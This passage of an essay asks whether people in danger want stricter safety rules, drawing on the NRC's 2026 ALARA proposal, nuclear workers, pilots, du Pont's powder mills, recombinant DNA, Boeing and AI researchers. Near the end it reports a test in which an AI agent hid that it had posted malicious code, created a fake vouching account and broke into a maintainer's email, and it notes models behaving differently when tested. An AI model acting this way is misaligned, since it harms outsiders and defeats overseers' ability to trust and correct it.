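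The experts' views on the actual limits were less radical. According to Camacho, 61 percent thought the 5-rem limit for workers should stay as it is, while 53 percent wanted to raise the limit for the public, which would loosen the rule that protects people outside the plant.

Older polls show that specialists liked nuclear power more than other scientists did. The political scientists Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter surveyed scientists around 1980 and discussed the results in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (1987). About nine in ten scientists wanted the development of nuclear power to continue, and support was even higher among nuclear specialists. This is not surprising, since people who distrust reactors are unlikely to spend a career on them. But an engineer can want more reactors without wanting fewer rules, because they may think that strict rules are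 what make reactors safe.

### The proposal to remove ALARA

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to revise all its regulations and to "reconsider reliance" on ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. In the order, Trump calls both flawed and blames them for making plants guard against radiation below natural levels. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists deadlines of nine months for proposals and eighteen months for final rules.

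Zhang (2026), in *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements*, reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright cited the Idaho report when he removed ALARA from his department's rules by memorandum in January 2026. The department did not hold a public consultation, but the NRC had to because it was changing regulations that bind private companies, hospitals and universities. After several delays, the NRC announced its proposal on 1 July and formally published it on 15 July. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called it potentially the most significant revision of the NRC's radiation standards since 1991.

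The NRC did not accept everything in the president's order. It kept the linear no-threshold model, which it still considers the most suitable basis for radiation protection, and found no alternative ready for use. It objected to how people apply ALARA. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), the NRC argued that many now read the rule as a demand to reduce doses "without a reasonable stopping point".

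Yet the agency had rejected much the same complaint before. In 2015, several petitioners asked it to abandon both the model and ALARA. The NRC refused, arguing that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It says it still holds this view but now considers the rule too unclear and subjective to keep. If people misread the rule, clearer guidance might have solved the problem.

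The proposal would keep the annual limits of 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. Below those limits, it would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which a company's duties grow with the expected dose. The company would have to train workers expected to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and measure the doses of those expected to receive more than 0.5 rem, both of which are already required. It could decline to add further protection by showing that it would cost too much, and the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable threshold.

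Without ALARA, a worker who asked for a lead blanket would have a weaker case. The employer could answer that the worker's dose is well below the 5 rem limit, or that the blanket would cost more to install than the $1,040 that avoiding 0.2 rem is worth.

A "planned occupational dose limit extension" would also let a company exceed the 5 rem annual limit and expose a worker to up to 10 rem in one year, provided that the worker's five-year average stayed within that limit. A contractor who received 10 rem in one year could then receive no more than 15 rem over the other four. *CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026), from the Committee to Bridge the Gap, an advocacy group that opposes the change, stresses that the five-year total could reach 25 rem. By the NRC's estimate of risk, that dose would give a worker about a 1-in-70 chance of a fatal cancer. But the present limit already allows 25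 rem in five years, so the extension would mainly let a worker receive it faster.

Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, promised that "our radiation dose limits remain unchanged". The numerical limits do remain unchanged, but the maximum dose a worker may receive in a year does not.

People who live near a plant could receive more radiation too. The NRC would raise the level for airborne releases from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year, calculated for an imaginary person living at the plant's boundary. It estimates that 70 years at the higher level would raise that person's risk of a fatal cancer from 4 to 9 in 10,000. Real neighbours live further away and would receive less. The operator of a plant that exceeded the new level would have to consider repairs, but if they cost too much, the operator could propose a higher level for that plant, up to the public limit of 0.1 rem.

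The expected savings are small. The NRC estimates them at $9.53 million a year for the industry, $704,000 for itself and $244,000 for the states that run their own radiation programmes, or about $10.5 million in total. If each person-rem of dose is valued at $5,200, an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel the savings. A 40 percent rise in reactor workers' doses, from an average of 0.09 rem to less than 0.13 rem, would be enough on its own. Amir Bahadori, a certified health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that the savings could also disappear if workers asked for higher pay because they felt less safe.

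These estimates cast doubt on some critics' claim that ALARA costs existing plants billions. The sceptics have a better argument about plants not yet built. Nieh said in Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) that operators of existing reactors should not expect major changes, because they settled their procedures long ago. But designers of new reactors have to guess how much shielding an inspector will find reasonable, and a wrong guess could force them to redesign part of the plant.

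The public had 45 days to comment, and the NRC refused about a dozen requests for more time. When the comment period closed on 31 August, the agency had received more than 1,750 comments, compared with 173 on an earlier proposal for new reactors that was open for 120 days. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 17 February 2027, nearly three months after the president's deadline. It does not appear to have issued the rule by early December 2026, so the plants it licenses must still follow ALARA.

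### Who took which side

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear companies' trade association, supported the NRC. Its chief nuclear officer, Doug True, told McDermott (2026, *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal*) that companies would keep working to reduce doses and would not "let everything run up to the limits". Companies have a financial reason to keep doses low, since work in highly radioactive areas is slow and needs more checks. But this reason is weakest where extra shielding costs more than the time it saves, which is where workers most need a rule.

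Other supporters of nuclear power did not want to go as far. Katy Huff, a nuclear engineer who ran the Energy Department's nuclear office under President Biden, argued against loosening the standards in *Scientific American*. Nuclear News' *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026) summarises her argument. Huff doubted that weaker rules would speed up construction. She also said that people accept radiation in medicine and industry because they trust experts to err on the side of caution, and warned that regulators could lose that trust if they loosened the rules without new evidence.

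By July, Huff sounded more open to change. She told McDermott that ALARA can be hard to regulate and that more clarity would help without harming the public. She had expected the NRC to define "reasonable" rather than scrap the principle, but she was willing to be persuaded that a graded approach would work as well.

Greenwald wanted to "mend it, not end it". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Reconsidering US Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300* points out that new reactors can easily meet the existing dose limits and are already getting licences. Investors also need rules that last for decades, and the next president could reverse a change that only one party supports.

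The American Nuclear Society wanted regulators to apply ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") as originally intended. *Moving past Sayre's Law on low-dose radiation*, a column the society published, put the point more bluntly: "Eliminating ALARA seems extreme, but emphasizing the 'R' is way overdue."

Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), three nuclear engineering researchers and a law professor at the University of Illinois, defend the principle in more detail in *Don't scrap ALARA—modernize it*. They argue that ALARA does not depend on the linear no-threshold model. If scientists adopted a different model, the value of avoiding a rem would change, but a plant would still have to weigh that value against the cost. They would require companies to do this openly and to consider several possible models.

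Joslin and colleagues also think ALARA can settle some choices that cost-benefit analysis cannot. Suppose two measures are both worth their cost, but one saves twice as much dose. They say ALARA favours the one that saves more, while efficiency alone cannot decide between them. Most economists would disagree and choose the measure with the larger surplus of benefits over costs. If the more protective measure is worth $10,000 and costs $9,900, and the other is worth $5,000 and costs $1,000, cost-benefit analysis favours the cheaper one. ALARA leads to a different choice because it gives safety some extra weight, and the sceptics dispute whether it should.

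The Health Physics Society, whose members work in radiation protection, had mixed views. In its position statement, the organization calls the idea that any dose could cause harm a "questionable premise", and its president, Mike Lewandowski, told Camacho that reducing doses far below the levels of known harm had cost society billions. But Craig Little, who represents the organization to federal agencies, told Zhang that there was no good model to replace the linear one. Little wanted more money for research into low doses, because without that research a new standard would be "just a policy decision".

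Individual specialists wanted a mixture of looser and stricter rules. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, likes both ALARA and the graded approach. But she would require companies to start measuring a worker's dose at 0.1 rem a year instead of 0.5, and would not allow anyone to exceed 5 rem without considering their lifetime dose. She also worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses.

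Kathryn Higley is president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, which Congress chartered to give scientific advice. She agrees with the sceptics about respirators, but told McDermott that the 5-rem limit becomes a concern once ALARA is gone. A worker who received 5 rem a year for 40 years would accumulate 200 rem, which by the NRC's estimate means about a 12 percent chance of a fatal cancer. The international standard is an average of 2 rem a year. The NRC had earlier decided that adopting this standard was not worth the cost because doses were already below it.

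The Union of Concerned Scientists objected to the whole proposal. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), its nuclear safety director, Edwin Lyman, accused the NRC of confirming that every dose carries a risk and then allowing higher doses "just to save the nuclear industry money". The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since a small risk can cost too much to remove. Lyman accepts that the ALARA principle allows such trade-offs, and told McDermott that the NRC should improve the principle. In *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network, an organisation of former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) staff, asked the NRC to start again or drop the proposal.

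Eleven state attorneys general, including those of Illinois and California, asked for the same thing, partly on legal grounds. Their *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026) notes that the EPA agreed in 1996 to leave airborne releases from these plants to the NRC because the NRC's rules would keep the dose below 0.01 rem a year. They argue that the NRC cannot raise the figure to 0.025 rem until the EPA has decided that this still protects the public with "an ample margin of safety". Illinois, which has more reactors than any other state, added that it supports new nuclear power and modern rules. The directors of state radiation programmes had separately warned the NRC about drifting from international standards.

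### Workers and managers

These responses seem to support the danger view. The United Steelworkers, whose members handle radioactive material, and Bradley Clawson, a retired fuel handler, condemned the Energy Department's changes. The companies' trade association welcomed the NRC's changes. The Idaho report's first author, John Wagner, was the laboratory's director.

But the union and the trade association were responding to different decisions. The union's protest concerned government sites, which handle weapons material and old waste as well as reactor fuel, so it isn't evidence of what maintenance crews at commercial plants think of the NRC's proposal. Some travelling contractors might welcome being allowed 10 rem in a year, because they could take another job after a high-dose outage.

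Organisations are also a poor guide to their members' opinions. A union protects its bargaining power, a trade association represents the companies that pay for it, and a professional society may word its statements to offend as few members as possible. The Health Physics Society had more than 4,000 members, including physicians, lawyers and engineers, when its president wrote to the NRC (Kirner, 2015). Its statements cannot show whether the specialists who accompany crews into radioactive rooms disagree with those who write procedures in an office.

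The danger view does not explain the proposal's most determined opponents well. Attorneys general, former EPA officials and the staff of the Union of Concerned Scientists don't do the plant work that exposes people to radiation. They defended ALARA on behalf of other people, or because they distrusted how the NRC had made its decision. Testing whether exposure itself makes a difference would require asking pipefitters, operators, designers and managers the same questions and comparing their answers with their dose records.

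### Wanting safety, a regulator or a particular rule

Much of the disagreement about what nuclear professionals want comes from conflating three attitudes. A person can want low radiation doses without wanting the government to require them. True promised that companies would keep reducing doses after the rule was gone. Oklo, a reactor start-up, told Camacho that it had publicly committed to ALARA but did not ask the NRC to keep the requirement.

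A person can also want a strong regulator and still dislike one of its rules. Wagner and colleagues would abolish ALARA but keep a binding limit of 5 rem. The American Nuclear Society's *Health physicists respond to EO* (2025) describes a paper in which several specialists, including Bahadori, asked for an independent regulator and wanted to keep the current dose limits, but also wanted a threshold below which regulators would ignore a dose. Someone who heard about only the independent regulator or only the threshold might count them as supporters or opponents of regulation accordingly.

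The sceptics are right that many nuclear professionals want regulators to relax how they apply ALARA, the principle that radiation doses should be kept as low as reasonably achievable, and that some want to abolish it. This counts against the claim that nuclear engineers simply favour strict rules. But strict regulation also includes proof of safety before a plant may run, inspections and penalties, and we can infer little about an engineer's view of those from a complaint about how much shielding ALARA requires.

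Engineers' views on the rest of the NRC's programme would be a better test of what they object to. The agency has drafted more than two dozen other rules under the same order, including one to rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who review its safety decisions. An engineer who wants to drop ALARA is objecting to a rule if they would keep the committee as it is, but may be objecting to the regulator if they would drop that too.

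## Whether people in danger ask for stricter rules

Organisations and well-known specialists made most of the public arguments about ALARA, so the dispute revealed little about whether people who receive more radiation want stricter rules. The model of personal danger predicts that they do, because a rule is worth more to someone whose life it is more likely to save. But the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens argued in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982) that people who take a dangerous job may persuade themselves that it is safe and then turn down protection.

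### How danger can make people refuse protection

Cognitive dissonance is the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Someone who thinks "I am a sensible person" and "my job could kill me" can end the discomfort by leaving the job or by deciding that it isn't so dangerous. Econlib, an economics website, describes the workers in Akerlof and Dickens's model as fully rational people who choose to be irrational.

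In a simplified version of the model, a worker takes a dangerous job for the extra pay. Protective equipment becomes available only in the second year. The worker can choose how dangerous to believe the job is. Believing in the danger is frightening, but a worker who ignores it has no reason to buy the equipment.

Let *q* be the true yearly chance of an accident, *A* what an accident would cost the worker, and *b* the chance that the worker believes in, anywhere from zero to *q*. A worker who believes in the full danger suffers fear worth *F* a year, and one who believes in half of it suffers half as much. If the equipment costs *s* and removes the danger completely, the worker buys it if

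*b* × *A* + *F* × (*b* / *q*) > *s*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 a year, an accident would cost $10 million, the fear that comes with believing in the full danger costs $8,000 a year, and the equipment costs $9,000. The expected loss from accidents is $10,000 a year, so the equipment is worth buying. But the worker will buy it only if they believe in at least half of the true danger, and believing in half brings $4,000 of fear in the first year. The table leaves out the first year's accidents because they are the same in every case.

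| The worker | Fear in year 1 | Equipment in year 2 | Expected accident loss in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes in half the danger | $4,000 | $9,000 | $0 | $13,000 |
| Believes the job is safe | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Believes the job is safe, but a law requires the equipment | $0 | $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 |

Akerlof and Dickens argue that without a safety law, a worker does better by ignoring the danger and going without safety equipment. A law requiring the equipment gives the best result, because the worker is protected without having to live with the fear.

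Workers who come to believe their job is safe might not ask for a safety law, because it would seem to cost them $9,000 and give them nothing. They might have voted for it before taking the job and against it a year later.

People who deceive themselves about a danger still take some precautions. With these numbers, a worker would still choose to believe in some of the danger and buy the equipment if it cost less than about $6,900. The workers who go without are those whose equipment costs nearly as much as it is worth, and many disputes over ALARA concern precautions of this kind.

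*Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996), an essay from the free-market foundation FEE, objects that voters and politicians can deceive themselves too, and that interest groups gain by frightening them. This is a good reason to doubt that lawmakers will choose the right rule, but it does not show that workers judge their own danger correctly.

Workers may also think their jobs are safe without having deceived themselves. Chikitani, writing on how economists value small risks of death, points out that when people are unsure how dangerous a job is, those who think it fairly safe are the ones who take it. Under either explanation, current staff would tell a survey that they feel safe. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to question people before and after they started work.

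### What nuclear plant staff believe

Nuclear plant staff seem calm about the risks of their work. For *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel* (1993), Kivimäki and Kalimo asked 428 employees of a nuclear plant questions from earlier surveys of the public and of industrial workers. The employees did not see hazards at work as a sizeable problem. They thought a serious nuclear accident was less likely than the public did, and they rated the overall risks of their jobs no higher than workers in other industries rated theirs.

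In *Perceived Nuclear Risk, Organizational Commitment, and Appraisals of Management*, Kivimäki, Kalimo and Salminen (1995) found that nuclear plant employees who thought an accident more likely were less committed to the organisation. Employees who trusted top management more also thought the plant was safer. Trust may make people feel safe, or people may lose trust in managers after seeing them cut corners. In either case, a worried employee may look for another job instead of asking for stricter rules.

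A survey of 236 people at two Swedish plants covered ten professional groups, so it is more useful for comparing people with different radiation doses. Respondents generally rated the radiation risk of their jobs as about average among a range of risks and were satisfied with the safety measures. Exceptions were most common among temporary workers hired by outside contractors. This fits the view that people in danger want stricter rules, because contract workers often do the dirtiest jobs. But they also have less secure work and less influence over how the plant treats them, and either could make them dissatisfied.

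The Swedish employees who knew less about radiation felt more at risk from it. Engineers and radiation specialists would therefore tend to worry less than a newly hired cleaner who received the same dose. This may help explain why so many specialists want looser rules. It does not settle whether they are right, because they may also worry less from having got used to radiation.

These surveys are consistent with self-deception, but the staff may have judged the danger correctly. Modern plants expose most of their workers to small doses of radiation, and accidents have killed very few of them. Akerlof and Dickens's model applies best where the danger is large and people still deny it. The Finnish and Swedish researchers did not set out to measure whether staff wanted stricter regulation. Their surveys can show only that many people who work near reactors do not feel the fear that supposedly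 drives them to ask for stricter rules.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Econlib describes a study of 496 workers in which those in industries with higher injury rates were more likely to call their jobs dangerous. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* reports a similar finding by the economist Kip Viscusi, who also found that workers who saw risks in their jobs were paid more for taking them. Workers who notice a danger may therefore accept higher pay instead of asking for stricter rules.

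Singleton's *Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life* compares workers' reports of their exposure to death on the job with the actual risk. The two were barely related among people who had not finished high school, but more closely among the better educated. This makes it less likely that nuclear engineers are badly mistaken about their own danger, though a mechanic or labourer at the same plant might be.

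People also misjudge particular dangers within a job. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville et al., 2005) reviews studies in which railway workers and builders underestimated the risks of routine tasks and overestimated those of tasks that were unfamiliar or had a bad reputation. People also tend to judge a risk one exposure at a time. By the estimate the NRC uses, the average measurable dose at an American reactor gives a worker about a 1-in-19,000 chance of a fatal cancer for each year of work. Over 40 years, the chance is about 1 in 480. Someone who thinks only about this year's dose may see little point in ALARA.

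### Airline pilots

Few workers share their customers' risks as fully as pilots do, and pilots' unions have campaigned for binding rules for decades. This is weaker evidence than it seems that danger leads people to ask for stricter rules, because the unions also stood to gain in other ways.

In the 1970s, the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, wanted three people in the cockpits of jets that manufacturers had designed for two. As a result, some airlines carried a third crew member on the Boeing 737 for years. By early 1981, the union was threatening a national stoppage over a new generation of two-pilot airliners. President Reagan appointed a task force, which concluded that two pilots could fly them safely, and the union accepted the result.

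A third crew member may have caught some mistakes, but also meant 50 percent more cockpit jobs on every flight. Airlines have since become much safer with two-person crews. The union now opposes proposals to let one pilot fly alone during part of a long flight. The safety argument is stronger in this case, because a lone pilot can fall ill, but the union's position also protects jobs.

Training rules have the same problem. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and a man on the ground. The victims' families and the pilots' union supported a 2010 law requiring airline co-pilots to hold the same type of licence as captains. That usually means 1,500 hours of flying, although both Colgan pilots had flown more than that. Regional airlines complain that the rule makes pilots scarce. The union denies that there is a shortage and defends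 the rule, but limiting the supply of new pilots tends to raise the pay of those already working.

Pilots' demands for rest are easier to connect to danger. In 2011, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set stricter limits on working hours for passenger pilots but left out cargo pilots because it calculated that including them would cost far more than the benefits were worth. A cargo plane crash kills few people, so preventing one adds little to the calculated benefits. Pilots at UPS, the parcel company, sued to be included and lost. A self-interested worker would want this rule even if it failed a cost-benefit test, because the airline pays for it and the worker's own life is at stake. However, pilots could also want shorter hours because they make the job more pleasant and force the airline to hire more people.

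The best evidence is the pilots' union's campaign for a second barrier to the cockpit. Airlines strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but a pilot still has to open the door to use the toilet. The union spent years asking for a barrier to block the way while the door is open, and in 2018 Congress required one on new airliners. The barrier does not add crew or make pilots scarcer, but it protects pilots and everyone else on the plane from attack, at the airlines' expense.

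People in danger do sometimes campaign for strict rules, and job interests don't fully explain why. But airline pilots have a strong union and are hard to replace, so their success is weak evidence of what an equally frightened contractor at a nuclear plant would do without that power.

### The du Pont powder mills

In 1802, Eleuthère Irénée du Pont founded a gunpowder works on the Brandywine River in Delaware. Safety writers often repeat a rule he is supposed to have posted there. Klein's *Two Centuries of Process Safety at DuPont* quotes the rule, which required someone from "top management" to personally run each new or rebuilt mill before any employee could go inside.

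The evidence for the rule is thin. Klein, who worked for DuPont, cites an archive document for the safety rules that the founder issued in 1811, but takes this rule from a 1995 book on the company's safety record. The phrase "top management" also sounds more like the twentieth century than the early nineteenth. The founder's son Alfred Victor du Pont described the company's original employment rules in an 1843 letter, part of which is reproduced in Hagley Museum and Library's *Powder Workers, 1820-1860*. New men had to work outdoors for a considerable time before entering the mills, and the company would not hire anyone from another powder works. The published passages do not mention managers going first.

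The owners shared the danger, whether or not the rule existed. Alfred du Pont, the founder's son, wrote that he and his brothers spent hours in the mills every day. The founder's house was so close to the mills that an explosion in 1818 injured his wife. Alfred's brother Alexis died in an explosion in 1857 after trying to put out a fire.

The owners also imposed strict rules on the works. They built mills with thick walls on three sides, so that an explosion would blow out towards the river. Burdick's *Gunpowder Industry* reports that workers wore boots held together with wooden pegs, because a metal nail could strike a spark, and that a notice in 1811 banned "all kind of play or disorderly fun". Even so, William Hulbert du Pont counts 288 explosions and 228 deaths between 1804 and 1921 in *Explosions at the Du Pont Powder Mills*.

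The worst explosion, in 1818, killed 34 people. The founder's daughter, who was 11 at the time, wrote decades later that a workman had stopped a mill because its machinery was making a strange noise. The superintendent accused him of laziness and ordered him to restart it. The workman obeyed, but said that "our lives would not be risked thus" if Mr du Pont knew. The superintendent had just reached his door at home when the mill exploded. She was repeating what another workman had told her father, so the exact words are doubtful.

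If the story is roughly right, the workman wanted the mill to stay shut but had no rule that let him refuse. The du Ponts faced some of the same danger and could change the works as they liked. They banned alcohol at the works after the explosion, which Burdick says people blamed on a foreman's drinking. Alfred du Pont wrote that only three of the remaining men had the nerve to start the surviving mills, and that the company had to break its rule against hiring from other powder works. After the disaster, the men evidently didn't believe the job was safe, and although they couldn't change the rules, they could still refuse to go back.

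These rules were private, and no federal agency inspected the industry. They show that owners who share a danger may impose strict precautions on their workers and themselves, but not that the owners would welcome a government inspector.

### Biologists and recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists faced that choice in the 1970s. They had learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might infect someone, and Berg postponed the experiment.

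Laboratory workers would have been the first at risk. In 1973, scientists at a conference wrote to the journal *Science* to ask for an inquiry, warning that some of the new molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public". In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until they understood the dangers better. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

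In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. More dangerous experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few would have to wait. Lawyers at the meeting also warned the scientists that they could be sued if a laboratory worker or anyone else fell ill, so they faced legal pressure as well as fear for their own health.

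In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar agreement but stricter in some respects. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their grants, but privately funded companies were not bound by them. Members of Congress then proposed laws that would cover everyone. One bill, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have put a new national commission in charge of the rules. Many biologists, including some who had called for the pause, lobbied against the bills, and none became law.

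The biologists had accepted rules that scientists helped to write and could easily change, but they resisted penalties and inspectors outside their control. This counts against a simple version of the view that people in danger ask for stricter rules. But by 1977 the biologists also had new evidence that the weakened bacteria were unlikely to cause an epidemic. A purely self-interested scientist would also have begun to oppose stricter rules as the danger seemed to shrink and the rules began to delay their work.

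Akerlof and Dickens's model also fits the timing, since the biologists became more confident of their safety once they were doing the experiments. But decades of similar work have not produced the epidemics people feared, so the biologists' confidence was probably justified. We can't separate the biologists' fear for themselves from their fear for the public in this case, because the same escaped bacterium could have harmed both.

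### Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

Boeing's office staff were in little danger from the 737 MAX, an airliner whose crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In January 2020, the company released internal messages in which employees mocked the aircraft, its simulators and the regulator. In February 2018, before either crash, one employee asked another, "Would you put your family on a MAX simulator trained aircraft? I wouldn't," and the colleague answered no.

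The exchange was about pilots trained on the new simulators, which had serious faults at the time, not about the software that later contributed to both crashes. Still, the two employees recognised a danger to other people, though they faced little of it themselves. Like Admiral Rickover, they judged the machine by whether they would trust it with their families, but they shared their concern only in private messages.

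Others at Boeing were working to prevent a stricter rule. The company wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, because requiring it would have made the new aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required the training. In another of the released messages, the chief technical pilot for the 737 promised to confront any regulator who tried to require it. A professional pilot can therefore oppose a training rule if the employer has enough money at stake.

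Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, had the same worry about family and acted on it. In June 2018, Pierson wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes, and asked Boeing to stop production until it had fixed the problems. Boeing kept the line running, and Pierson retired that August. After the first crash, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive and board, then contacted federal investigators and later testified to Congress. Pierson was in no more danger than the colleagues who kept their doubts to themselves, but had more authority than most of them and, after retiring, no job at Boeing to lose.

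## What AI researchers stand to lose and to gain

Boeing's office staff could protect themselves from the 737 MAX by not flying on it, but AI researchers who fear a catastrophe have no similar way to protect themselves. If an AI system killed most of humanity, the dead would include the people who built it and their families, however safe their offices were.

Some people in the industry think this could happen soon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The worry is about future systems, and Hubinger added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control.

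Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. In November, he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant AI systems would control what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them, and that he thought it "reasonably likely many people would die". Because a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, a researcher's own chance of death would be lower than the chance of a takeover.

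Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him calling 10 percent "a not unreasonable estimate".

### Comparing the danger with a reactor worker's

A 10 percent chance of death over ten years is about 1 percent a year. The table compares this with the nuclear risks estimated earlier, again valuing a life at $10 million.

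| Person and danger | Yearly chance of death | Value of removing the danger for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor worker, average measurable radiation dose | 1 in 19,000 | $500 |
| Reactor worker, severe accident | 3 in a million | $30 |
| AI researcher, if extinction has a 10 percent chance in ten years | 1 in 100 | $100,000 |
| AI researcher, if extinction has a 0.1 percent chance in ten years | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 |

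Even if Hubinger's figure is a hundred times too high, an AI researcher faces about twice the yearly risk that a reactor worker faces from radiation. On these numbers, AI researchers are in less danger than nuclear engineers only if the chance of catastrophe is very small.

But the radiation estimates are more reliable than the extinction estimates, because they come from the health records of large groups of people who received known doses. The extinction estimates are personal judgements about an event that has never happened, and Axios notes that inside a lab, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Nobody can show that 10 percent is closer to the truth than 0.1 percent, or that either figure is accurate.

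The danger from AI also depends little on a person's job. A pipefitter at a reactor receives more radiation than an accountant in the same town, but an AI catastrophe would threaten both the AI researcher and the accountant. Fear for their own lives therefore gives researchers the same reason to want regulation as everyone else. They may know more about the danger than most people, but they also have more to lose from regulation.

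A reactor worker who is afraid of radiation can escape it by finding other work, but an AI researcher who leaves a lab is in as much danger from AI as before. A rule that binds the labs may be the only protection available, which strengthens researchers' selfish reasons to support one.

### Harm that falls on other people

The opposing argument starts with the harm AI already does to people other than its researchers. When a criminal uses a model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner loses the money. A test that Field describes also harmed an outsider rather than Anthropic's researchers. In the test, which the UK's AI Security Institute conducted, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the person who maintained the code got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, set up a fake user to vouch for the code, and broke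 into the maintainer's email.

Job losses are a partial exception, because AI also automates work at technology companies, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* discusses. Still, a researcher with valuable shares can cope with losing a job more comfortably than most people.

AI researchers also have nothing like the dosimeter that shows a maintenance worker how much radiation they have received. A high reading warns the worker while there is still time to act, but working on a model that will later prove dangerous causes no early symptoms. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the extinction warnings as a "hazard" because no harm has yet occurred.

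Researchers do see warning signs in how their models behave. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios that models now recognise when somebody is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the warning signs harder to interpret.

Researchers get so little feedback that they can easily believe whatever suits them. In Akerlof and Dickens's model, workers persuade themselves that a dangerous job is safe. AI researchers have an added temptation to do the same, because they own shares that would lose value if the public became frightened.

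Bias could also lead researchers to overstate the danger. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, attributes the sudden spread of extinction talk partly to the idea that "fear sells". Some people dismissed Hubinger's statement as marketing because it came weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. That explanation does not fit Coxon well. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of Coxon's shares in the company would have vested, but still owned shares in OpenAI, a previous employer.

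Anthropic's prospectus for the share sale is weaker evidence of what people there believe. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), but companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one they left out.

Many AI researchers doubt that a catastrophe will happen. If they are right, the remaining harms mostly hurt other people, and the popular argument that researchers face little personal danger is correct.

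### Weighing the danger against the shares

In the model applied earlier to nuclear workers, a purely self-interested person favours a rule if *d* × *L* > *c*, where *d* is how much the rule reduces their own chance of death, *L* is the money value they put on their life, and *c* is what the rule costs them.

An AI researcher might value their life at $10 million and own $5 million of shares in a frontier lab. Suppose a proposed rule would cut their chance of death by 1 percentage point and the value of the shares by 5 percent. The lower risk would be worth $100,000 to the researcher, but the shares would lose $250,000, so the researcher would oppose the rule. They would break even if it cut their chance of death by 2.5 percentage points. These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows how much a real rule would reduce the danger or the share price.

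A rule cannot remove more danger than the researcher thinks there is. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills them, as they see it, and *r* the fraction of this danger that the rule removes. If the rule takes a fraction *s* off shares worth *W*, the researcher favours it if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *s* × *W*

If *p* is 10 percent, the rule has to remove a quarter of the danger for the researcher to break even. If *p* is 25 percent, removing a tenth is enough. If *p* is 1 percent, the researcher loses money even if the rule removes all of the danger.

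| Researcher | Cut in chance of death | Value of the lives counted | Gain from the rule | Loss on shares | Favours the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 point | $10 million | $100,000 | $250,000 | No |
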